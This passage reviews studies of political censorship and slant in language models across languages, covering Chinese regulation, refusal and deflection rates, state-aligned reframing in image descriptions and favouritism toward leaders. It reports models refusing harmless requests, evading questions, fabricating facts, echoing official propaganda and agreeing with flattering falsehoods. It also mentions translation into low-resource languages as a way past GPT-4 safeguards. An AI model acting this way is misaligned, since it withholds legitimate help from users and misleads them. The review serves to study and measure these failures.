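Pan and Xu found three patterns among the completely inaccurate answers. In the first, which they call refutation, the model disputes the question. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and added that everyone should obey the law.

Avoidance means leaving out the central fact. When asked about internet censorship in China, a model answered that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

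Fabrication means that the model invents an answer. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Inaccurate answers can do more harm than refusals, because a user who is refused knows that something is missing. Pan and Xu acknowledge that inaccurate answers can come from sparse knowledge as well as from filters, and OpenAI's models also gave some. The answer about Wei repeats an official position, which is hard to explain by ignorance, but a model that had seen little text about Liu might have guessed.

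### China's rules for generative AI

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in China. Article 4 requires adherence to "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

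Providers must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

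*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, describes some of the practical requirements. A developer must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which probably includes the names of top leaders and words such as "Tiananmen" and "Xinjiang". A model may also refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. But the companies most likely write those questions themselves, so a model can pass while refusing many other harmless questions that touch on a sensitive subject. Pan and Xu found a possible example when DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect the reason was nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong. By November 2025, 611 services had registered.

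The regulator also checks what companies do after launch. In its public account of a campaign against AI misuse that ran from April to July 2025, it reported, for example, that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. By this account, the rules affect both models' training data and the filters around them.

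### Whether the rules explain the refusals

Pan and Xu argue that regulation is probably an important cause of the gap between Chinese and American models. They test this against other explanations: that Chinese models learn from already censored text, that their developers serve a market with different demands, and that their technology is weaker.

Censored training text is probably not the whole explanation for the refusals. Most of that text is in Chinese, so it should make models refuse mainly in Chinese. Every model tested in both languages did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The American models were also trained on some Chinese web text, yet they hardly ever refused in Chinese.

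This comparison can't fully separate the effect of regulation from the effect of censored training text. The rules protect the Chinese public from banned content, so a company that wants to comply has a reason to be stricter in Chinese than in English, and this could also produce a language gap. American models are also trained on far less Chinese text than Chinese models are, which makes them an imperfect test of how such text affects a model.

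The 30 less sensitive questions help test the explanations based on markets and technology. If Chinese models were generally cautious or less capable, they should do worse on these questions too. But most of the gap in refusals disappeared, as did most of the difference in length, apart from GPT-4o's unusually long answers. This is good evidence against general caution but weaker evidence against censored training text, because Baidu's censored search engine returned information on these subjects. Chinese web text would therefore cover them well even if chatbots were not regulated. Some of the choices are also debatable, since the list counts the Great Chinese Famine as less sensitive, but not the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to it.

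Pan and Xu used a version of ChatGLM released before the rules took effect on August 15, 2023, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models released later. American models changed little over the same period, which suggests that the rules may have increased refusals. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain why it refused less often.

Pan and Xu state that their study can't establish a cause, because they compared existing models and couldn't observe the same model with and without the regulation. Training data and engineering choices may account for part of the gap. Pan and Xu also didn't test whether changes in wording matter, such as calling Ai Weiwei an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist.

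*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such comparisons can depend on which models they include. The researchers gave four Chinese and four American models harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, and non-political requests of similar severity. The refusal gap between the two groups was 18.4 points larger on the political requests. However, when the researchers reassigned the country labels in every possible way, 24% of the assignments gave a difference at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the difference to −0.9 points.

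### The same request about China and about elsewhere

Liu and colleagues got much clearer results by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen about lawful and peaceful political activity. Some asked for help organising a petition, strike or public meeting, and others for help researching or writing something alone. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

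| Models | Refused when set in China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

These figures are for requests in English. A general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain them, because the activity was the same in all three columns. The American models aren't subject to the Chinese approval process but show a weaker form of the same tendency, so regulation can't be the only cause. A model may, for instance, have learned from its training text that organising a protest in Beijing is dangerous.

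The Chinese models also refused requests to organise other people more often (59.7%) than requests to research or write alone (32.6%). This was true even when the activity supported the government, where they refused 53.7% of organising requests and 23.6% of solo ones. The gap was only 8 percentage points for non-political events such as a charity book drive. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors were more likely to remove posts that could bring people together than posts that criticised the government. This similarity makes a link with Chinese censorship more plausible, but it doesn't show whether the models acquired the pattern from rules, training text or both.

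The refusals only partly match the censors' priorities, since the Chinese models also refused 42% of the requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. The models seem able to distinguish such criticism from attempts to organise people. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests.

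### Deflection in place of refusal

Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. The extra refusals for organising barely changed, at 29.2 points in Chinese and 27.1 in English. When the models withheld help, they usually refused openly in English but deflected much more often in Chinese, by sending the user to official channels or hedging the answer so heavily that it was of little use. Deflections made up 23.0% of the answers to political requests in Chinese and 2.2% in English.

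One of the English examples shows how similar a refusal and an evasive answer can be. When asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city, the Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan. When the same request named Chinese cities instead, it wrote that citizens have the right to express their opinions in accordance with the law, and directed the user to official channels. Liu and colleagues describe this as a refusal, but a keyword search might miss it because it contains no phrase like "I can't help with that".

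Counting only refusals can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose a chatbot refuses 30% of political requests in English and deflects another 2%, while in Chinese it refuses 15% and deflects 23%. The refusal rates here are invented, but the deflection rates are rounded from real figures. The chatbot seems more open in Chinese because it refuses half as often, yet it withholds help from 38% of Chinese requests and 32% of English ones.

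The study's main result was that the difference in refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries was 62 points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. When the researchers counted deflections as failures to help, the difference in Chinese grew but remained smaller than the one in English. The models therefore treated China more like other countries when the request was in Chinese, but the effect was smaller than refusals alone suggest.

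This seems to conflict with Pan and Xu's finding that models refuse more in Chinese. However, Pan and Xu asked for information about a subject, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with an activity and tested newer models. Open refusals by Chinese models are evidently not always more common in Chinese.

The figures for deflection are also less certain than those for refusal. Two AI systems graded the Chinese answers, and Liu and colleagues call these grades preliminary. Even people find deflection hard to judge. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), two people independently labelled 128 Chinese answers to political questions. They agreed perfectly on which were refusals, but their agreement on evasive answers was only 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI graders may also label too many answers evasive. In another set of 96 answers, Google's Gemini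 2.5 Flash marked 43 as evading the question in line with Chinese government positions, and the human grader agreed on only 14. Such errors could inflate the 23%, although they would have to be far more common in Chinese than in English to explain the whole difference.

### Models that answer in English but refuse in Chinese

Frank tested small open models on eight subjects that are sensitive in China, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong. The 32 English questions covered four levels of bluntness, from neutral to provocative, but the 16 Chinese questions used only the two bluntest levels, so the two sets don't match.

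For several models this doesn't matter, because they answered every English question, including the blunt ones. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused none of the 32 English questions and three of the 16 Chinese ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused none in English and two in Chinese. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. It clearly had the information, because it gave detailed and historically accurate answers in English, even to the most provocative questions. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also refused only in Chinese, so the pattern isn't limited to Chinese developers.

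The mismatch does matter for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which refused four questions in each language, or 12.5% of the English set and 25% of the Chinese set. But if all four English refusals were on blunt questions, the refusal rate on comparable questions would be the same in both languages.

The counts are also very small, which can make differences misleading. In a wider screening of models from the same project, Frank reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matched questions about other countries, based on eight questions of each kind. With 32 of each, the difference fell to 9 points.

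Counting refusals alone would have missed much of what the human reviewers found. They rated 88% of GLM-4's Chinese answers as accurate. Qwen2.5-7B refused only one of the 16 Chinese questions, fewer than GLM-4, but the reviewers rated just 3% of its answers as accurate and found propaganda framing in 94%. Phi-4-mini evaded the question in 59% of its answers. Open refusals fell to zero in the newer Qwen 3.5 models, which gave answers with state-aligned framing instead.

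An independent developer known as xlr8harder found a similar language gap in larger models, TechCrunch reported. The developer gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters was "quite compliant" in English but answered only about half of the requests in Chinese. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less likely to answer in Chinese, as was R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity had modified to remove its censorship.

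The R1 1776 result suggests that retraining a model to answer sensitive questions may work less well in some languages than in others. Xlr8harder's theory is that the models' willingness to answer doesn't carry over from English, and that the scarcity of political criticism in Chinese training text makes this worse. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the requests into Chinese, and he had no way to check the translations. If some were harsher or less clear than the English, the models may have been reacting to the wording. A fluent speaker could have reviewed the 50 short requests fairly quickly. Without that review, the test is only supporting evidence for the larger studies.

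### Refusals about other governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models with requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). One of the models was made by Meta, which set up the trust that funds the board to review decisions about content on Meta's platforms.

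On average, the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the permissive ones, but rates differed widely between models. The figures include some deflections, because the researchers counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
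| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

The researchers sent all the prompts in English from an internet address in Australia. They used one language partly to keep differences in language ability from affecting the results. The 20-point gap therefore reflects the subject of the request, and the study can't show whether a request for the same flyer in Thai or Arabic would be refused more or less often.

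The reasons models gave for refusing were inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at times citing a general rule against criticising political leaders, but produced all five flyers against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, which don't apply to a user in Australia. The Oversight Board cautions that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused.

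The two groups of countries differ in more than their speech laws. Protesting is more dangerous in the restrictive countries, and a model may decline to write a flyer because it could endanger the user. Answers to a separate question fit this explanation. When models advised against joining a protest, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk for restrictive countries, compared with 12% for permissive ones. Taiwan's refusal rate also doesn't fit the legal explanation, since it was the fifth highest of the ten despite Taiwan's strong protections for free speech. The gap between the groups was specific to flyers and poems. Models refused requests for a yes-or-no political opinion 41% of the time for both groups.

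In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) questioned ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They asked about Vladimir Putin's government and, for comparison, about the Russian opposition and American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine offered the information.

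Bard's refusals generally matched censorship guidelines reportedly issued by the Russian authorities and revealed in leaks from the Russian search company Yandex. This doesn't establish that Google followed those guidelines, since a company could block the same names simply to avoid controversy. Urman and Makhortykh also found that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed, so users had no reliable way to know what was restricted.

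Fewer refusals aren't always better, because a refusal at least avoids giving false information. In the same study, the chatbots gave false information more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English, and Bard was more prone than the others to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that declined many questions in *Model Audit*, often citing a policy of non-interference when asked about a leader outside China. These products have since changed.

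### Needless refusals in English

Chatbots don't always refuse less often in English than in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the openings of 4,900 sentences about social groups, in English and in Swahili, and asked the models only to finish them. A typical opening was "A [group] is known for", with the name of a religious, ethnic or other group filled in.

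GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, or 3.4%, and none of the Swahili ones. Of these refusals, 104 were for prompts about race or ethnicity. GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person", 11.8% of those about an "Asian person" and 8.9% of those about a "Jewish person". Zhang and colleagues consider the refusals needless because the openings were neutral and Gemini refused none in either language. Although the prompts were not political questions, the results show that whether a model refuses can depend on the language in which a group is named.

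Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 reacts to particular English words more than to their meaning, which would fit with safety training done mainly in English. Only about 0.01% of the web archive Common Crawl is in Swahili, and developers probably have few Swahili examples of what to refuse.

The researchers translated the prompts with Google Translate, and native speakers found grammatical errors and wrong words, including an invented term for "Sikh". These errors could have prevented some refusals, since a model can't react to the name of a group that it doesn't recognise, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the result doesn't depend on translation quality at all. But bad translations are unlikely to account for zero refusals in 4,900 prompts, many of them about groups with common Swahili names. The paper describes in detail how the researchers graded stereotypes and tone, but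 not how they identified refusals in Swahili, so they may have missed some.

Swahili users got better service in this test. The same weakness in safety training can let harmful requests through. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, who translated harmful requests into languages with little training text and got past GPT-4's safeguards almost 80% of the time.

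## Political slant in open-ended answers

A chatbot that does not refuse a political question can still favour one side in its answer. To measure this, researchers ask models to write ordinary texts, such as letters, reports and news articles, and assess the stance of each one. These tasks are closer to everyday use than a questionnaire, but the results depend on what the researchers treat as neutral.

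### Writing about China and the United States

Lim and Röttger gave their 36,000 prompts to two American models (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3). Neutral texts were the most common for every model in both languages, but the mix of favourable and critical texts changed with the prompt language. The balance in this table is the share of favourable texts (only or mostly favourable) minus the share of critical ones, calculated from the published figures.

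| Model | Only favourable, China issues: English | Chinese | Balance, China issues: English | Chinese | Balance, US issues: English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | −18.0 | 23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | −14.3 | 28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | −22.2 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | −27.8 | −10.6 | 3.1 | 8.0 |

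In English, all four models wrote more critical texts than favourable ones on the China issues, and the two Chinese models were only a little less critical than the American ones. In Chinese, every model except Llama wrote more favourable texts than critical ones. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a shift in the same direction for GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

On the US issues, the Chinese models became more critical when prompted in Chinese, while the American models became more favourable. A generally warmer tone in Chinese therefore can't explain the Chinese models' warmth on the China issues. The American models also became more favourable on the China issues, by a much larger margin. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts make answers less favourable to the United States, but on average this was true only of the Chinese models.

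These balances are only a rough guide to how a model treats a country. For example, one of the US issues is closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text that praises this cooperation counts as favourable.

### Language compared with developer

Lim and Röttger also asked whether the prompt language or the developer's country mattered more. They measured the effect of language by comparing the English and Chinese answers of models from the same country, and the effect of the developer's country by comparing American and Chinese models in the same language. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same mix of labels. The average divergence was slightly higher for language (0.0663) than for the developer's country (0.0559).

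The difference is statistically significant but small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation. It also rests on only two models from each country, and a different pair could reverse it. The averages hide large differences between issues:

| Issue | Effect of language | Effect of developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.348 | 0.104 |
| China's handling of COVID-19 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
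| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.224 | 0.088 |
| Treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.172 | 0.467 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.167 | 0.414 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.021 | 0.096 |

Language had a larger effect than the developer's country on 19 of the 30 China issues, but a smaller one on 20 of the 30 US issues. Lim and Röttger write that language effects were strongest on Chinese sovereignty and human rights. This is inconsistent with their figures for the Uyghurs and Tibet, where the developer's country had more than twice the effect of language. American and Chinese models differed widely on these two issues in English and even more in Chinese.

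### Locating a model's neutral point

Lim and Röttger's labels depend on a judge's idea of a neutral text. Amayuelas and colleagues instead compared each model's neutral texts with its own one-sided arguments. To test a model on climate change in Thai, for example, they first asked it for ten texts in favour of environmental policies, ten against them and ten with no side specified. One of the English prompts for the first group was "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies". The neutral prompts replace "supporting" with a word such as "regarding".

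An embedding model then turned each of the 30 texts into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Next, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the 20 one-sided texts. It learned how much weight to give each number so that the weighted sum, z, came out high for texts in favour and low for texts against. The classifier converts this sum into p, the probability that a text belongs to the "for" group, and then into a score, s:

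p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), s = 2p − 1.

A text that strongly resembles the arguments against the policies scores close to −1, and one that strongly resembles the arguments in favour scores close to 1. If z is 0, the classifier gives both sides equal probability, so p is 0.5 and the score is 0. If z is 1.1, p is about 0.75 and the score is 0.5.

Finally, the researchers applied the classifier to the ten neutral texts and averaged their scores to get the model's neutral point on climate change in Thai. If the neutral point were, hypothetically, 0.5 in Thai and 0.1 in English, the model's supposedly neutral texts would be closer to its own case for environmental policies in Thai than in English. The researchers repeated the procedure with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

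They did this for 11 models from five countries, in 16 languages and on 14 topics, which made 2,464 combinations and about 74,000 texts. They trained a new classifier for every combination, so the English texts did not affect the Thai scale.

The method's scores match human ratings more closely when averaged by topic than for single texts. Three people rated samples in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, and their ratings of individual texts had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.37 with the scores. Two people's ratings of the same English texts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. When the researchers averaged the ratings and scores for each topic, the correlation between them rose to between 0.51 and 0.77.

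The scores also have no fixed political meaning. Some of the positions the models had to argue for and against are vague, such as "urban mobility" for public transport and "medical services" for healthcare. Few people oppose medical services, so it isn't clear what a shift towards that side would mean to a voter.

### What the fivefold ratio means

Amayuelas and colleagues report that language explains about five times as much of the systematic variation in neutral points as the choice of model does. They calculated this by dividing the variance of the scores among its possible sources.

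| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences among the ten neutral texts in one combination | 88.0% |
| Language, alone (1.0%) or together with topic (6.4%) | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or together with language or topic | 1.4% |

Language accounts for 7.4% of the variance in where answers fall and the model for 1.4%, which gives the fivefold ratio. These figures are 62% and 12% of the systematic variance, which is the 12% of the total left after setting aside differences among the ten texts. The ratio therefore describes averages over many prompts. For someone who sends a single prompt, language accounts for only 7.4% of the variation, and most of the rest depends on how they phrase the request.

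The variance ratio also exaggerates how much more the results moved with language than with model, because variance is in squared units. On the neutral-point scale, changing the language moved the result by 0.284, just over three times the 0.085 from changing the model.

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the 88% to prompt wording, but they can't say which features of it matter. The subtopic, the type of text and the choice of synonym together explained 6% of the differences within a combination. At most 45% came from prompts that affected all the models in the same way. The rest could come from models reacting differently to the same wording or from imprecise scores.

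Lim and Röttger found that language and developer mattered almost equally. The two studies seem to disagree, but Lim and Röttger chose issues in which one of the developers' countries has a direct stake, while Amayuelas and colleagues chose general topics such as education and crime. Their method also measures each model against its own arguments. If one model writes more favourably than another in all three kinds of text, the difference largely disappears from the results, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

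### The limits of shared translations

Political slant varied by language in a similar way across models. The researchers predicted each model's pattern from the average of the other ten, and the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.61 on average, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise. One possible reason is that the models learned from similar text in each language.

All 11 models received the same translated prompts, so a quirk of translation could look like a shared effect of the language. For example, if the Thai phrase for "algorithmic governance", the position used for AI regulation, sounds more threatening than the English one, every model might write more critically in Thai. Testing more models with the same prompts can't separate the effect of the translation from the effect of the language.

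The researchers' test with synonyms only partly addresses whether slanted translations contributed to the language effect. They compared neutral words such as "about" and "regarding", but used only one translation of each topic and position in each language. Of the 7.4-point language effect, 6.4 points were specific to particular combinations of language and topic, where a slanted translation of a topic would show up. The translation checks flagged none of the topic names or positions, but such checks can miss connotations.

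The widest gap between languages was on democracy, where neutral texts in Arabic were 1.67 units closer to the case in favour than those in Japanese. Some of the largest gaps are hard to explain by politics, such as a difference of 1.2 units between Chinese and Portuguese on public transport, in the same direction for all 11 models. Language explained 11.4% of the variance on democracy and 2.8% on renewable energy. The researchers expected language to have a larger effect on topics that involve values than on technical ones, but found no reliable difference.

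No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't correct the models with a single adjustment for each language. The researchers detected no relationship between the neutral points and public attitudes in the World Values Survey on any of the 11 topics they could compare, but with only 16 languages, they could have missed a moderate one.

### A lean that models share

A model can treat a topic the same way in every language and still favour one side. In Amayuelas and colleagues' test of even-handedness, the main judge found that models helped one side more than the other in 14.5% of the pairs of texts for and against a position. These imbalances were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. Models helped the side in favour more 11.5 times as often as they helped the side against more. They also refused to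 write the case against a position almost three times as often as the case for it.

The researchers conclude that switching models doesn't remove this lean. It was present in all 11 models, but its size varied widely. The judge rated 69.2% of pairs from Cohere's Aya Expanse as even-handed, compared with 98.8% from Mistral Large and 99.6% from Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini was also the judge, but the other two candidate judges didn't rate its texts lower. A user who switched from Aya to Mistral Large or Gemini 3 Flash would get much more balanced help.

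### Descriptions of politically sensitive images

Many chatbots now accept images as well as text, and their description of a protest photograph may reflect a government's account of the event. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine small open models that accept both, seven of them Chinese. They collected 21,708 answers, half of them to Chinese prompts, about images of subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Tibet.

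| Models and prompt language | State-aligned framing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models, Chinese | 15.98% | 3.38% |
| All nine models, English | 5.85% | 4.87% |
| Seven Chinese models, Chinese | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Seven Chinese models, English | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Two other models, Chinese | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Two other models, English | 1.6% | 3.6% |

All nine models adopted the official account more often in Chinese, although refusals were slightly less common in that language overall. State-aligned framing was about as common when the Chinese models answered in English as when the other two models, from Meta and Mistral, answered in Chinese.

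About three quarters of the state-aligned answers replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one. In one, a column of tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square became a military parade, and in another, a detention facility became a vocational training centre. Half openly endorsed the government, and 15% deflected criticism, for example by pointing to other countries. Some answers did more than one of these. These proportions were almost the same in both languages, so the prompt language affected how often the models adopted the official account but not how they did it.

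The type of request mattered more than the language. When Yang and colleagues named a person or event in text and asked for an introduction, 36.5% of the answers were state-aligned and 25.0% were refusals. When they showed an image of the same subject and asked for a description, the rate of state-aligned framing fell to 9.8%. The lower rate may reflect failed recognition rather than greater honesty, because a model that doesn't recognise a dissident in a photograph can't repeat the official account of that person. Half of all answers were plain descriptions of images, and another quarter described test images that were mostly cropped, blurred or otherwise altered, so the overall rates would have been much higher if more of the questions had been in text.

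The evidence on developer origin is less certain. Claude Opus 4.7, the main judge, found state-aligned framing 3.2 times as often in the Chinese models as in the others. A second judge, GPT-5.5, and a panel of three human experts put the ratio at about 1.6. The comparison includes only two models from outside China, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Claude missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered state-aligned, so the true rates are probably higher. The missed answers affect the gap between languages only if Claude missed more of them in one language than in the other.

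### Four generations of Qwen

Yang and colleagues also compared four successive Qwen models. These figures combine answers in Chinese and English.

| Model | State-aligned framing | Refusals | Median answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 |

Between the first model and the last, refusals fell by 4.4 points and state-aligned framing rose by 28.2. The researchers describe this as a move from refusal to reframing, but the drop in refusals would explain less than a sixth of the increase even if every lost refusal had become a state-aligned answer.

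Most of the rise must therefore have come from questions that the older models would also have answered. Changes in how Alibaba trained the models could explain this. Longer answers also give a model more room to include an official claim, and newer models may recognise more of the people and events in the images. The four models also differ in size, and the last has a different architecture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes and that four models are too few to establish a trend.

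### Official phrases in answers about other countries

Chinese models can bring official positions into answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS tested this in April 2026 with 40 questions about each of 37 places, on topics from food to human rights. When its researcher asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, the answer began with Australia but soon turned to the Chinese Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development.

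Claude scored each answer from 0 (no needless mention of China) to 3 (the answer barely addressed the country in question and resembled official Chinese rhetoric). The table shows the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics that scored 2 or 3.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
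| Average | 24% | 59% |

The topic mattered far more than the friendliness of a country's relations with China, which made little difference. On how a country treats its political opposition, 23% of English answers and 65% of Mandarin answers scored 2 or 3. Qwen's problem was much narrower. On each country's policy towards Taiwan, 86% of its English answers scored 2 or 3, and that question alone accounts for more than half of its 14% average.

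The size of the language gap is uncertain because CEIAS asked each question only once and used automatic translation. It also ran the Mandarin test almost four weeks after the English one, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies. These companies may run different versions of a model or add their own instructions, so a change of host between the two dates could have affected the comparison. However, such a change probably would not have produced such large increases for three models and none for the fourth.

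Qwen's steady result may not hold for all Qwen models. CEIAS tested a version with 397 billion parameters on questions about other countries. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had the highest rate of state-aligned framing in Yang and colleagues' study of images, where all the models did worse in Chinese.

### Favouritism towards a home country

If a developer's country shapes its model, the model might favour that country's leader. Chang, Weener, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, tested this in March 2025 by asking DeepSeek, GPT-4o, xAI's Grok and a model from the French company Mistral to rate six leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Ratings are easier to compare than essays, but they show less of what a user would read.

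DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings among the places tested. Mistral didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did. All four models rated Joe Biden positively and Donald Trump negatively, so the American models had no general preference for American presidents. These results don't support a general rule that models favour their home countries.

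Chang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o the questions in simplified and traditional Chinese. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English, and its preference for Xi was strongest in simplified characters. GPT-4o's ratings varied with language in broadly similar ways, although it rated Xi much lower.

A slant that is obvious in a chatbot's written answer may not show in its numerical rating. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to explain its rating of Xi, it wrote in its intermediate reasoning that it needed to avoid commentary on domestic policies, then declared resolute support for his leadership in its answer.

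In another experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to view each leader, then asked how far they agreed with false claims. The more favourable the assigned attitude, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as a story that Vladimir Putin had knelt before Xi. This shows that the models kept their answers consistent with an assigned attitude, but it is weaker evidence that a slant learned in training has the same effect.

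### When English follows the official line more closely

The usual pattern can reverse. In October 2025, the China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and propaganda, published a small test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts spoken questions. Its researcher Alex Colville asked the model "Is negative international public opinion about China a national security risk?" three times each in English, Chinese and Danish.

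In Chinese and Danish, the model answered the question. It wrote that foreign criticism wasn't a security risk in itself, and described how the Chinese government manages opinion abroad through state media, cultural institutes and social platforms. All three English answers avoided the question, instead praising China's role in the world and blaming negative opinion on misinformation, misunderstanding or deliberate smears.

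Colville suggests that the authorities, and Alibaba in complying with them, may treat English speakers as a priority audience for official messages. That would fit China's wider efforts to influence opinion abroad, but nine answers to one question can't establish a motive. The English wording may instead have been closer to examples Alibaba used to train the model to give an official reply. Rephrasing the question a few times in each language would have helped to test this.

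Other results also suggest that the official line isn't always strongest in Chinese. DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan's sovereignty were also closer to Beijing's position in English. In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, a Qwen3 model's English answers aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. When the older Qwen2.5 was asked about China's international reputation, its answers listed criticisms in English, Malay and Vietnamese but not in Thai or Hindi.

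Colville and colleagues used only three prompts for each question, so these examples can't be used to estimate how often English answers are the more official ones. They are still a reason to include a third language in such tests. With only the Chinese and English answers from Qwen3-Omni, a researcher couldn't tell which language was the exception. The Danish answers suggest that it was English.

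## Political questionnaires given in several languages

Political questionnaires turn a person's opinions into a position on a chart or a list of matching parties. Researchers give them to language models because the questions are fixed, the answers can be scored without a judge, and many of the tests already exist in several languages. The scores are easier to compare than measures of stance in free writing, although the same score can mean different things in two languages.

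### From answers to a position

The Political Compass is an online test with 62 statements. Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, and the website calculates an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) explains that the formula is secret, so researchers reconstructed it by submitting different answers and recording the scores.

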